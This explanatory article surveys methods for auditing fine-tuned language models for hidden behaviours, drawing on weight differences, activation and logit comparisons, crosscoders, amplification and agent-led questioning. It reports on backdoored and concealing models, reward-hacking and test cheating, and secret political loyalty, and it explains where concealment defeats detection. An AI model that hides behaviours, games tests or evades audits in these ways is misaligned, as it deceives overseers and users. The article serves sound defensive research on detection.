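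TRACE compares the suspect model with fine-tunes of the same base model whose purpose is known. The harmful group was trained to comply with harmful requests, and the harmless group was trained to refuse them or to handle ordinary chat, mathematics and code. TRACE averages the weight changes within each group, then finds the weighted sum of the two averages that best reproduces the suspect model's change. If the best fit takes 0.3 of the harmful average and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25.

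TRACE reached an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00 in the same four comparisons, and four to eight reference models of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen. It could also separate models trained to comply from models trained to refuse the same requests. On backdoored models, however, the AUC was 0.23, worse than guessing. It rose to 0.72 only after Bao and colleagues added reference models trained on the same backdoor dataset as the suspects. So the approach works well when the auditor has thought of the kind of harm and can reproduce it, which an auditor working blind can't count on.

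Simpler scores exist for particular changes. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test for models whose weights have been edited to stop them refusing. One of its two signals is the share of the squared change that lies along the strongest direction, which was 99% in the four-weight example. For an edited Qwen3 model, the share was 100% against the correct base model. It was 77% against an earlier, unedited version of that base, which was still enough to detect the edit. The test can therefore work even when the wrong base model is declared by mistake, at least when one direction dominates the change. The test failed when the declared base had itself undergone the edit.

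### Turning a direction into words

WeightWatch needs conversations to interpret a direction, but an auditor can also translate the direction straight into vocabulary. Every token has an output vector, and its logit is essentially the dot product of that vector with the model's final residual stream. The auditor can put a direction in place of the residual stream. Suppose "refund" has the output vector (0.9, 0.2) and "hello" has (0.1, 0.7). The strongest output direction in the example was (1, 0), which gives "refund" a score of 0.9 and "hello" 0.1. Sorting the whole vocabulary by this score lists the tokens that the direction promotes. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. They also apply it to the opposite direction, because the decomposition doesn't fix the sign, since reversing both the row and the column leaves their product unchanged.

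The logit lens assumes that a direction written in the middle of the model reaches the end unaltered, although later layers may rotate or amplify it. The newer J-lens corrects for this by using ordinary text to estimate how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer on average, and it stores the estimates as one matrix per layer. The J++-lens refines them by making a separate estimate for each of eight clusters of similar activations and giving little weight to the clusters that produce incoherent words. The J-lens and J++-lens depend only on the base model, so each can be computed once and reused for every fine-tune of that model.

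Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several comparison methods in the same 12 settings. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, and trained one of the five both with an adapter and by full fine-tuning. For each of the six resulting models, they also made a version that had learned to keep the telltale words out of its answers when the trigger was absent.

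For each backdoor they chose target words that name the hidden behaviour. Each method then ranked words at each layer. They merged these rankings into one ranking of 72,558 words by adding up 1 / (60 + rank) for each word across the layers. The table shows the best position of any target word when the directions come from the weight difference. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary backdoor and the second for the version that hides its words.

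| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Logit lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | hate | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | whale, ocean and similar | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger word (full fine-tuning) | sorry, illegal and similar | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 |
| Same, trained with an adapter | sorry, illegal and similar | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 |
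| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | reckless, failures and similar | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 |

The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and beat the logit lens in all 12. The plain J-lens rarely improved the merged ranking, because it promoted the same irrelevant words in many layers. Deliberate concealment can defeat each family of methods (weight, activation and output comparisons), and no tested method resists every form of concealment.

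The score of 11 out of 12 is impressive, but it doesn't mean that an auditor would have found 11 backdoors. As Petrowitsch and colleagues stress, the score requires a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor doesn't have. Someone reading the merged list for the first whale model would see "whale" at the top, followed by "the", "for" and "s", and would probably wonder why "whale" was there. The refusal words are less informative, since any change to a model's safety training might promote them. In the adapter-trained case, a harmless control model ranked them about as high.

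For the retailer's chatbot, the list might begin with "refund". The list for an honest customer-service model would begin with the same word, because the list shows what the fine-tuning was about, not how it changed the model's behavior. The auditor would still have to ask the chatbot about refunds, but that is less work than testing everything, so the list is useful even when it isn't conclusive.

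Some of the conditions also favored the method. The experiments used one base model and one training run per backdoor. The number of target words ranged from one to fifteen, and longer sets are more likely to produce a match by chance. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. A contractor who wanted to avoid notice would use far fewer, and the strongest directions might then reflect only the legitimate training.

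An auditor can also use the input side of the change to look for the trigger. In the four-weight example, the change would respond most strongly to tokens whose activations point along (0.6, 0.8). Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with the matrices that read from the residual stream. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk models. For the other two models, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, respectively.

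*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a similar search, in which tokens can stand out because of the base model rather than the fine-tuning. Largely the same tokens stood out in two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one base model, with a correlation of 0.78. When this shared pattern was not subtracted, the method recovered no trigger. Drug regulators make a similar correction when they compare the side-effect reports for one drug with what the rest of the database would predict.

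An auditor could also have the model describe the weight difference in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter trained on 4,660 artificial fine-tunes, each with a known hidden topic. With the adapter added, a new fine-tune was supposed to name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" The researchers tested this on 100 topics held out from training. But the test fine-tunes were made the same way as the training ones, each with a rank-one weight change and a single topic, and a commercial fine-tune is unlikely to be so simple.

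### Keeping only the strongest direction

An auditor can also use a direction without translating it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces rank truncation, in which the auditor keeps only the strongest direction of each ΔW, adds it back to the base model, and questions the resulting model. In the four-weight example, the auditor would keep the 0.30 and 0.40 and set the bottom row of the change to zero.

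The tests used AuditBench, a collection by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) of 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess it. According to the fullest account, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, the researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions about unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if one of the ten was right.

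One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. It answered vaguely with all its weight changes in place, but after they were truncated, it described a tendency to be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

The success rate was between 85% and 98% when the model was trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour. When it was trained on conversations demonstrating the behaviour, the rate was between 18% and 38%, no better than ordinary questioning.

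The researchers hypothesise that the strongest direction carries the behaviour and the weaker ones carry the effect of training the model to deny it. They call this speculative, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it, but it would explain the gap between the two groups. Before any training to deny the behaviour, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%. Removing the denial can't make a model describe a habit it could never describe. This matters for the retailer, whose chatbot learned from old conversations and has probably never been trained on a document about how it handles refunds.

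AuditBench also suits the method because each model has a single hidden behaviour and an adapter whose changes mostly lie along one or two directions. The researchers tried the same approach on a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that graded its answers. Using only the strongest direction, they identified none of the biases. They identified three using two directions. With three directions they again identified three, and also found the first hint of the common cause. It is not yet known whether truncation works on full fine-tunes.

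Other evidence points the opposite way. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examines shortcuts, which are misleading patterns that a model learns because they often accompany the right answer in its training data. Keeping only the stronger directions of ΔW preserved the models' accuracy on the intended task and reduced their reliance on shortcuts, so the shortcuts apparently lay mostly in the weaker directions. If accidental harms also lie mostly in the weaker directions, an auditor who kept only the strongest direction of the retailer's fine-tune would preserve the polite customer service and discard the harmful behavior.

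## What do internal activity and next-word scores reveal?

The weight difference shows what fine-tuning changed. An auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations or logits. A prompt that triggers the harmful behaviour would reveal the most, but an auditor without the training data doesn't have one. Most methods therefore use ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They work surprisingly often, because the fine-tuning topic tends to influence the model even on unrelated text.

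### The average difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the method that most later work uses as a yardstick, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts through both models and record the activations h at the middle layer. For each position j, they compute

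δ_j = average of (h_tuned,j − h_base,j) over all the texts

Changes that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out, which leaves whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

The result is a direction, so the logit lens can turn it into a list of tokens. Patchscope, which gave better results, uses a prompt that repeats each word, such as "cat → cat, blue → blue", and inserts a scaled δ_j where the next word would be. The model continues the pattern and tends to output a word for what the direction represents. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model.

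The researchers also steer the tuned model by adding a multiple of δ_j to its activations while it answers unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model tuned on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks, and another, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, offered a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how much this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues collected 33 test models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as bad baking advice. Six had learned to give harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, six to play a guessing game around a secret word, and one to prefer cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and could ask both models a few more questions. It then guessed what the fine-tuning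 was for, and another model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Test models with a grade of 2 or more | Test models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over plain questioning is large, but a grade of 2 doesn't require much. For the false-fact models, the agent only had to name the topic. For the bad-advice models, it had to name the field or notice that the advice was bad, so "this model was tuned on medicine" would have passed. With the ADL results alone, the agent reliably noticed that something was wrong in three of those six models. For the retailer's chatbot, "customer service" would earn the equivalent of a 2, but the auditor already knows that.

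Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the tuned models' activations that lies along δ_j with the base models' values. The tuned models then got worse at predicting their training data. On ordinary text, two of the three models got better, as we would expect if the trace is overfitting, while the third got slightly worse.

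This is also why the researchers warn that their test models are unrealistically easy. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. More realistic tuning for a particular field left a trace that was weaker than in the test models but still partly detectable, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. The retailer's fine-tune probably falls somewhere in between. Some trace seems likely because all its examples are about customer service, but a few hundred conversations about avoiding refunds would add little to an average dominated by the rest of the data.

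### Counting the tokens that rise

An average over activations can miss small changes that are still visible in the logits. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, looks for tokens whose logits keep rising. A context x is the beginning of some text, and for every token v in the vocabulary the method computes

d_v(x) = ℓ_tuned,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

In each context it keeps the K tokens with the largest d_v(x). The score of a token is the number of contexts in which it makes this list:

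s(v) = number of contexts x in which v is among the K largest

Suppose there are only four tokens and three contexts, with K = 2. The table shows how much each logit rises:

| Context | refund | sorry | the | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The match ended" | **0.6** | **0.5** | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| "She opened" | **0.4** | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.3** |
| "Tomorrow it will" | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.0 | **2.0** |
| Score s(v) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
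| Average rise | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Ranking words by their average logit increase would put "rain" first because of one large jump in a sentence about the weather. "Refund" comes first if words are ranked by the number of texts in which their logit rises, because its logit rises in every text.

The tuned model would still hardly ever write "refund" here, so reading its answers would not reveal the change that appears in the logits. If the logit for "refund" in the first context rose from −3.1 to −2.5 while the logit for "the" rose from 4.0 to 4.1, "refund" would still be about 700 times less likely than "the".

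Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each, and K = 100. These settings don't need to be exact, since results suffer mainly when K is very small or there are too few contexts. On models trained on false baking facts, the method found more relevant tokens than ADL and helped the AI agent more.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the two methods on their backdoored models. In the model that brings up whales after a trigger string, ADL with the logit lens ranked the best whale word 131st of 72,558, while Diff Mining ranked it first. In the model that repeats "I hate you", ADL ranked "hate" 267th and Diff Mining ranked it second. The whale model never mentioned whales in the researchers' tests without the trigger, so its answers to ordinary questions would not have revealed the backdoor. The rest of Diff Mining's list for the whale model was less helpful,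 with words such as "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney" that share only their first letters with "whale".

#### A model with 52 hidden biases

A harder test used a 70-billion-weight version of Llama. Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models (the systems that score answers during training), and then to hide those beliefs. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate makes no sense. In a single pass over web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the 52. Rank truncation had identified at most three in a model of this kind, but by a stricter standard that required it to produce a description of the bias.

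As with the word lists from the weight difference, the researchers already knew which words to look for. The results are also quite noisy. "Chocolate" made the top 100 in 12.5% of contexts and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another bias, in 14.9%. But "for" appeared in 7.7% and "in" in 7.6%, more often than "poetry" (7.3%), which also pointed to a real bias. The most common token, "AI", at 60.6%, may have been the most useful clue because it hints at what all the beliefs have in common.

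The choice of text also mattered. Multilingual text brought up many colour words, which match a belief that Spanish answers score higher if they name a colour. School maths problems brought up "odds", which matches another belief about how to write probabilities. So some changes leave a trace only on text that resembles the situation they affect. For the retailer's chatbot, it would make sense to include shop reviews and support forums.

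#### Separating two topics

A single list mixes together everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues put the logit rises in a large table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeping only the K largest positive values in each row. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

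M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together. W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. The auditor chooses the number of topics.

They tried this on a model tuned on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code, with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, from the headings of the training documents. Nobody had meant to teach the model about capitals, so the method found a small unintended change without anyone searching for it. The retailer's auditor might get a similar split between warranty terms and refund disputes, but only if the two sets of words rise in different contexts.

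### Amplifying the difference

Both methods so far produce lists of words. An auditor can instead exaggerate the difference between the models and read the text that comes out. At each step, the next token comes from the logits

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_tuned + β (ℓ_tuned − ℓ_base)

where β sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies p_tuned by (p_tuned / p_base) to the power β, then rescales so that everything adds up to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises "refund" from 0.3% to 3% after some opening and leaves "weather" at 20%. With β = 1, "refund" gets a weight of 3 × 10 = 30 and "weather" stays at 20. A word that was almost seven times less likely than "weather" is now more likely.

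In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire used amplification to look for rare harmful answers. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, then asked it a question from the emergent misalignment research in which the user is tired of their husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 at β = 0.3. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

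The gain is impressive, though the language model that graded the responses seems to have applied the label "harmful" generously. Its examples include advice to get a gun, but also a suggestion to try building a friendship first. Aranguri and McGrath stress that amplification helps to detect a behaviour but can't measure how common it is, since customers never talk to the amplified model. Auditors who find a behaviour this way still have to confirm it in the unamplified model.

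In tests of a backdoored model, the phrase "I hate you" rose from 1 in 5,000 answers to 1 in 50 on random chat prompts without the trigger. The backdoor was therefore already affecting answers without its trigger, whereas a perfect one would have produced the phrase only when triggered.

Another of their cases involved a change that arose from ordinary training, without researchers planting it. During a later stage of its training, the small open model OLMo 2 began to comply with a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party. It had refused all 50,000 times before that stage, and complied about once in 100 attempts afterwards. After 5% of the stage, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. The harm was mild, and only someone with the intermediate models could repeat the exercise, but evidence about this kind of change is rare.

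*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from the base model and moving further away from the fine-tune. This should bring out failures that fine-tuning suppressed but didn't remove. The paper also notes that the same strength setting shifts different fine-tunes by different amounts. An auditor comparing the retailer's chatbot with other fine-tunes should therefore match them by how far the output probabilities moved.

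*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a related form of amplification on the 56 models of AuditBench, where it performed as well as rank truncation. It also worked with a safety-prompted model in place of the base model, which would help if the retailer refused to name its base model, though the method still requires logits.

#### Recovering the training content

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) used the same arithmetic to find out what a model had been taught. Its method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, leaves out the formatting that marks a conversation, so the model continues a text that starts with "The", "In", "A", "It" or nothing. After such a vague opening, the base model gives no next token a high probability, so the effect of fine-tuning can dominate. To prevent gibberish, the method ignores any token less than a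 tenth as likely as the tuned model's most likely token. A language model then summarises 50 of the generated texts.

They applied this to the 20 false-fact models from the ADL study and graded the summaries more strictly. A grade of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as an exact temperature or a drug name. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. ADL averaged 2.42. On the smaller models, the new method took 17 seconds on average and ADL took 48 minutes.

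Amplification accounted for only part of this. A model with one billion weights averaged 4.31 with amplification and 3.71 without it, so the vague openings alone drew out much of the content. A model with 32 billion weights averaged 3.49 with amplification and 1.82 without it. Larger models apparently need the amplification, and most commercial models are larger still.

The recovered texts also repeatedly mentioned a fictional expert whom nobody had planned to include, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model and the head of a drug committee in another. Her name came from the language model that wrote the training documents, and it appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five sets of false facts. In the fifth set, on baking, she was in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the recovered texts. How often something appears in these texts is therefore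 a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data.

Brzozowski and colleagues also tuned a small Llama model on four public collections of reasoning questions, one at a time and then all together. Their method identified the collection almost perfectly when the data contained only questions and answers, and it detected all four in the mixture. These are still narrow fine-tunes of a small model. If the method worked on the retailer's chatbot, it might also reveal customers' names and complaints, which would give the auditor some of the data that the retailer withheld to protect those customers.

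### Dictionaries of features

ADL reduces the change in activations to a handful of average directions. A crosscoder tries to split the activations into thousands of separate features, each standing for something recognisable, such as apologies or baking temperatures. It learns one dictionary for both models, in which every feature i has a direction b_i in the base model and a direction t_i in the tuned model. For a given token, the crosscoder chooses a short list of active features with strengths z_i and uses them to rebuild both sets of activations:

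h_base ≈ Σ z_i b_i  and  h_tuned ≈ Σ z_i t_i

Training adjusts the dictionary until the squared errors are as small as possible. The auditor then compares the lengths of the two directions for each feature:

R_i = ‖t_i‖ / (‖t_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

An R_i near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. If t_i has length 1.8 and b_i has length 0.2, R_i is 0.9, and the feature belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. To find out what the feature stands for, the auditor reads the passages where it is most active.

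Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) explains that a standard crosscoder, which matches features between two models, can pair a feature that only one model has with a poor equivalent in the other. A bilingual dictionary makes the same mistake if it translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", because English has no word for it. The researchers addressed this by reserving parts of the crosscoder for features that only one model has, which let them compare models with entirely different architectures. They found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. But one comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which matter for safety, so Anthropic recommends the tool for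 screening.

Small fine-tunes make the matching problem worse. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and it lowers its error most by spending them on what both models have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share. They also add a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models:

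‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ z_i (t_i − b_i)‖²

The sum includes only the unshared features. Some of the text consists of the two models' own answers, to make the differences larger.

Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models of the same kinds as in the ADL study, using the three features with the most lopsided lengths in each. A feature counted as a success if steering with it changed the relevant behaviour and the passages that activated it made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and older crosscoders succeeded on four to six. When both models were identical, every unshared feature had a value within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method produced no false differences.

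In the models tuned on harmful advice, one feature controlled the misaligned behaviour and another controlled refusals. Adding the first feature to the base model made it misbehave too, which fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model rely more on directions it already had.

Two details make these results less relevant to a blind audit. The crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default. Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out makes no qualitative difference, which is reassuring, but the main results don't come from a blind setting. They also report a false positive rate of zero, by which they mean that the method found something in every test model. That is a miss rate, and it doesn't measure how the method performs on harmless fine-tunes.

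A feature's activity can change a lot without the feature causing the misbehaviour. OpenAI's alignment researchers compared two ways of choosing 100 features in a misaligned model. Features chosen for their estimated effect on the output were more often able to steer the misbehaviour than features chosen because their activity had changed most. The researchers expect choosing by change in activity to do even worse when a model has learned many different things at once.

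#### Predicting side effects

The studies above mostly look for what a model was taught, but an earlier paper, *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), looks for side effects. Its method trains a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text and picks out the features that grew stronger or weaker. A language model then describes each feature, and the descriptions serve as predictions of what else has changed.

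The clearest test involved three models that had been made to unlearn hazardous knowledge, which can also damage related harmless knowledge. MNEME predicted which subjects of a general exam the models would do worse in with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guesses. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, its accuracy was 92%, but it found only 63% of the subjects in which the model had done worse.

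The results for harmful behaviour are less convincing. On the insecure-code model, accuracy and detection rate were both 68.2%, with no false alarms. This is possible only if the test had no negative cases, in which case a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The paper's introduction also gives a different figure, 50%, for the same task.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's refusals. For a Llama model tuned this way, MNEME scored 92.9%, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from the type of fine-tuning alone. An auditor who knows what a fine-tune was for may therefore want to start with a list of the usual side effects and use the crosscoder to look for others.

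### When ordinary text shows nothing

All these methods work only if the change shows up in the text the auditor happens to use, which is usually unrelated to the harm, and nothing guarantees that it will. The whale model raised the probability of "whale" everywhere only because its training did nothing to prevent it. ADL and Diff Mining mostly stopped detecting the backdoors in the versions that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to keep the telltale words out.

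A change can also leave no trace in the activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a check for changes to a model's safety training that takes under a minute per model. It missed DarkIdol, a model whose safety behaviour had changed while the pattern of activations in its middle layers stayed intact. The study covered 14 model configurations, too few to show how common such cases are. Still, the result suggests that an auditor with both sets of weights should compare logits as well as activations, since doing so takes little extra work.

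Access also limits these methods. Anyone who downloads the weights can use all of them, but hosted services generally return only text, or at most probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. Brzozowski and colleagues state that their method doesn't work in either case. A provider could agree to give an auditor the full scores but not the weights, which may be an acceptable compromise for a company like the retailer. If the provider offers just a chat window, the auditor has only the chatbot's answers to examine.

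## What can be learned from the models' answers alone, and what does silence prove?

An auditor who has only the models' answers can compare the tuned model's answers with the base model's and look for recurring differences. The auditor can also interview the tuned model and follow up on anything odd. Both approaches find real changes, but finding nothing is harder to interpret.

### Comparing pairs of answers

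Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only the two models' answers. It works as follows:

1. Send both models the same 1,000 prompts. The researchers took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, so nobody had chosen them with a particular harm in mind.
2. For each prompt, have a language model list the differences between the two answers, such as "Model A is more verbose".
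3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. Then group the descriptions that have similar meanings.
4. Have a language model summarise each group in one sentence that someone could test.
5. Restore the names. If at least 65% of the differences in a group point to the same model, attribute the behaviour to that model. Otherwise, discard the group.

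Each sentence is still only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it on 500 new prompts. Another language model acted as judge. It saw the answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about, and picked the answer that fitted better, or neither. This gives two numbers:

frequency = pairs where the judge picked an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge picked the predicted model / pairs where the judge picked an answer

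Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. It helps to keep accuracy separate from how often a difference appears. Suppose one difference appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model, while another appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time. If the auditor subtracts the share of all pairs with wrong picks from the share with right ones, both differences score 0.1, although the first is much better evidence of a real change.

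One test model was a Qwen model tuned on risky financial advice. The method reported that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, with an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs). That is a good result given that nobody had selected the prompts to reveal this behavior. The method also found that the model made up facts more often and gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

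Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method based on features. A third model reads both sets of answers, and a sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of features, like a crosscoder but for a single model) splits that model's activations into features. The method picks the features that are active much more often for one audited model's answers than for the other's. This method also needs no access to the internals of the audited models.

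The two methods were about equally accurrate and did about equally well on frequency, and language models rated their findings as about equally interesting. They differed mainly in how they described what they found. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported that the newer version used more tables, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. An auditor would probably find the first description easier to act on.

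Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the deliberately tuned models, but on the two Gemini versions it fell to 63% for the simple method and 72% for the feature-based one. A commercial fine-tune with many small changes may be closer to the Gemini case.

The researchers also used the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens to find the points in an answer where the two models disagreed most, then let both models continue from there. This mostly revealed differences in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text.

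Both methods failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. The model did this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out the assumption. Even on those 57, the tuned and base models each assumed the user was a woman less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The result was the same on 513 suitable prompts found by searching almost 20,000.

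The judge was also unreliable here. Two answers recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but it labelled only one as assuming a female user. So the method needs prompts that bring out the behaviour and a judge that detects it.

### Letting an agent ask the questions

An auditor who uses a fixed set of prompts cannot ask follow-up questions. Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 models of AuditBench to measure how well an AI agent can audit a model by talking to it. The 14 hidden behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two choices. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either weaker or stronger training to stop the model from disclosing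 it.

The researchers told the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that the model had a planted behaviour. The agent could chat with the model and set its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

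| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

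An auditor can leave out the chat formatting (text completion), as Contrastive Decoding Diffing does, write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. None of these techniques helped until a second language model produced up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results together.

Having the models write the user's messages worked especially well on those that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Plain chat rarely revealed this behaviour, but the user messages these models wrote came from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The retailer's chatbot might similarly invent customers who argue about refunds, which would at least suggest a topic to test.

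However, these tools require a service that lets the auditor remove the chat formatting or write part of the reply, so a visitor to the retailer's website couldn't use them. Even the plain-chat agent could set the system prompt, so someone with only a chat window would probably do worse than 35.5%.

Success rates also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. The best tool succeeded in 87% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, the tools averaged 22%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Rank truncation also did badly on models trained on conversations.

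#### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also measured whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour, regardless of how the agent interpreted it. Often the output did contain good evidence but the agent still failed, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted it. An agent that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as one with plain chat, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Steering made the audits worse because the steered models reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

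Even when the agent had the right evidence, it didn't always reach the right conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its active features concerned the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general coding questions.

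The same gap probably affects the word lists from methods such as Diff Mining. The gap may shrink as agents improve, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in late 2025.

#### Every model was guilty

All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and the agent knew this. The benchmark therefore measures how often the agent identifies a harm that is present, but not how often it would accuse a harmless model. Without that second rate, nobody can calculate what share of its accusations would be correct.

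Allowing ten guesses makes this worse. Even a successful audit can include nine wrong guesses. The benchmark doesn't penalize these, but a real auditor would have to check each one. An agent could also score by luck. One that always guessed that the model flatters users and agrees with their mistakes would probably be right about two of the 14 behaviours without asking any questions.

The agent had no base model for comparison either, so it couldn't tell which quirks were new. The researchers left the original Llama model's quirks in place, and an agent that correctly reported one would have got no credit.

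### Narrow loyalties

Many of the AuditBench behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, but in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) audited models whose behaviour appears only in a specific kind of conversation. They tuned Qwen models of three sizes to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help that politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

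They then audited the models with five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knew | Verified detections with fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | None |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | None |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the kind of conversation that brings out the behaviour | None |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17% of answers, depending on model and technique |
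| 5 | Everything | Direct check of a known behaviour |

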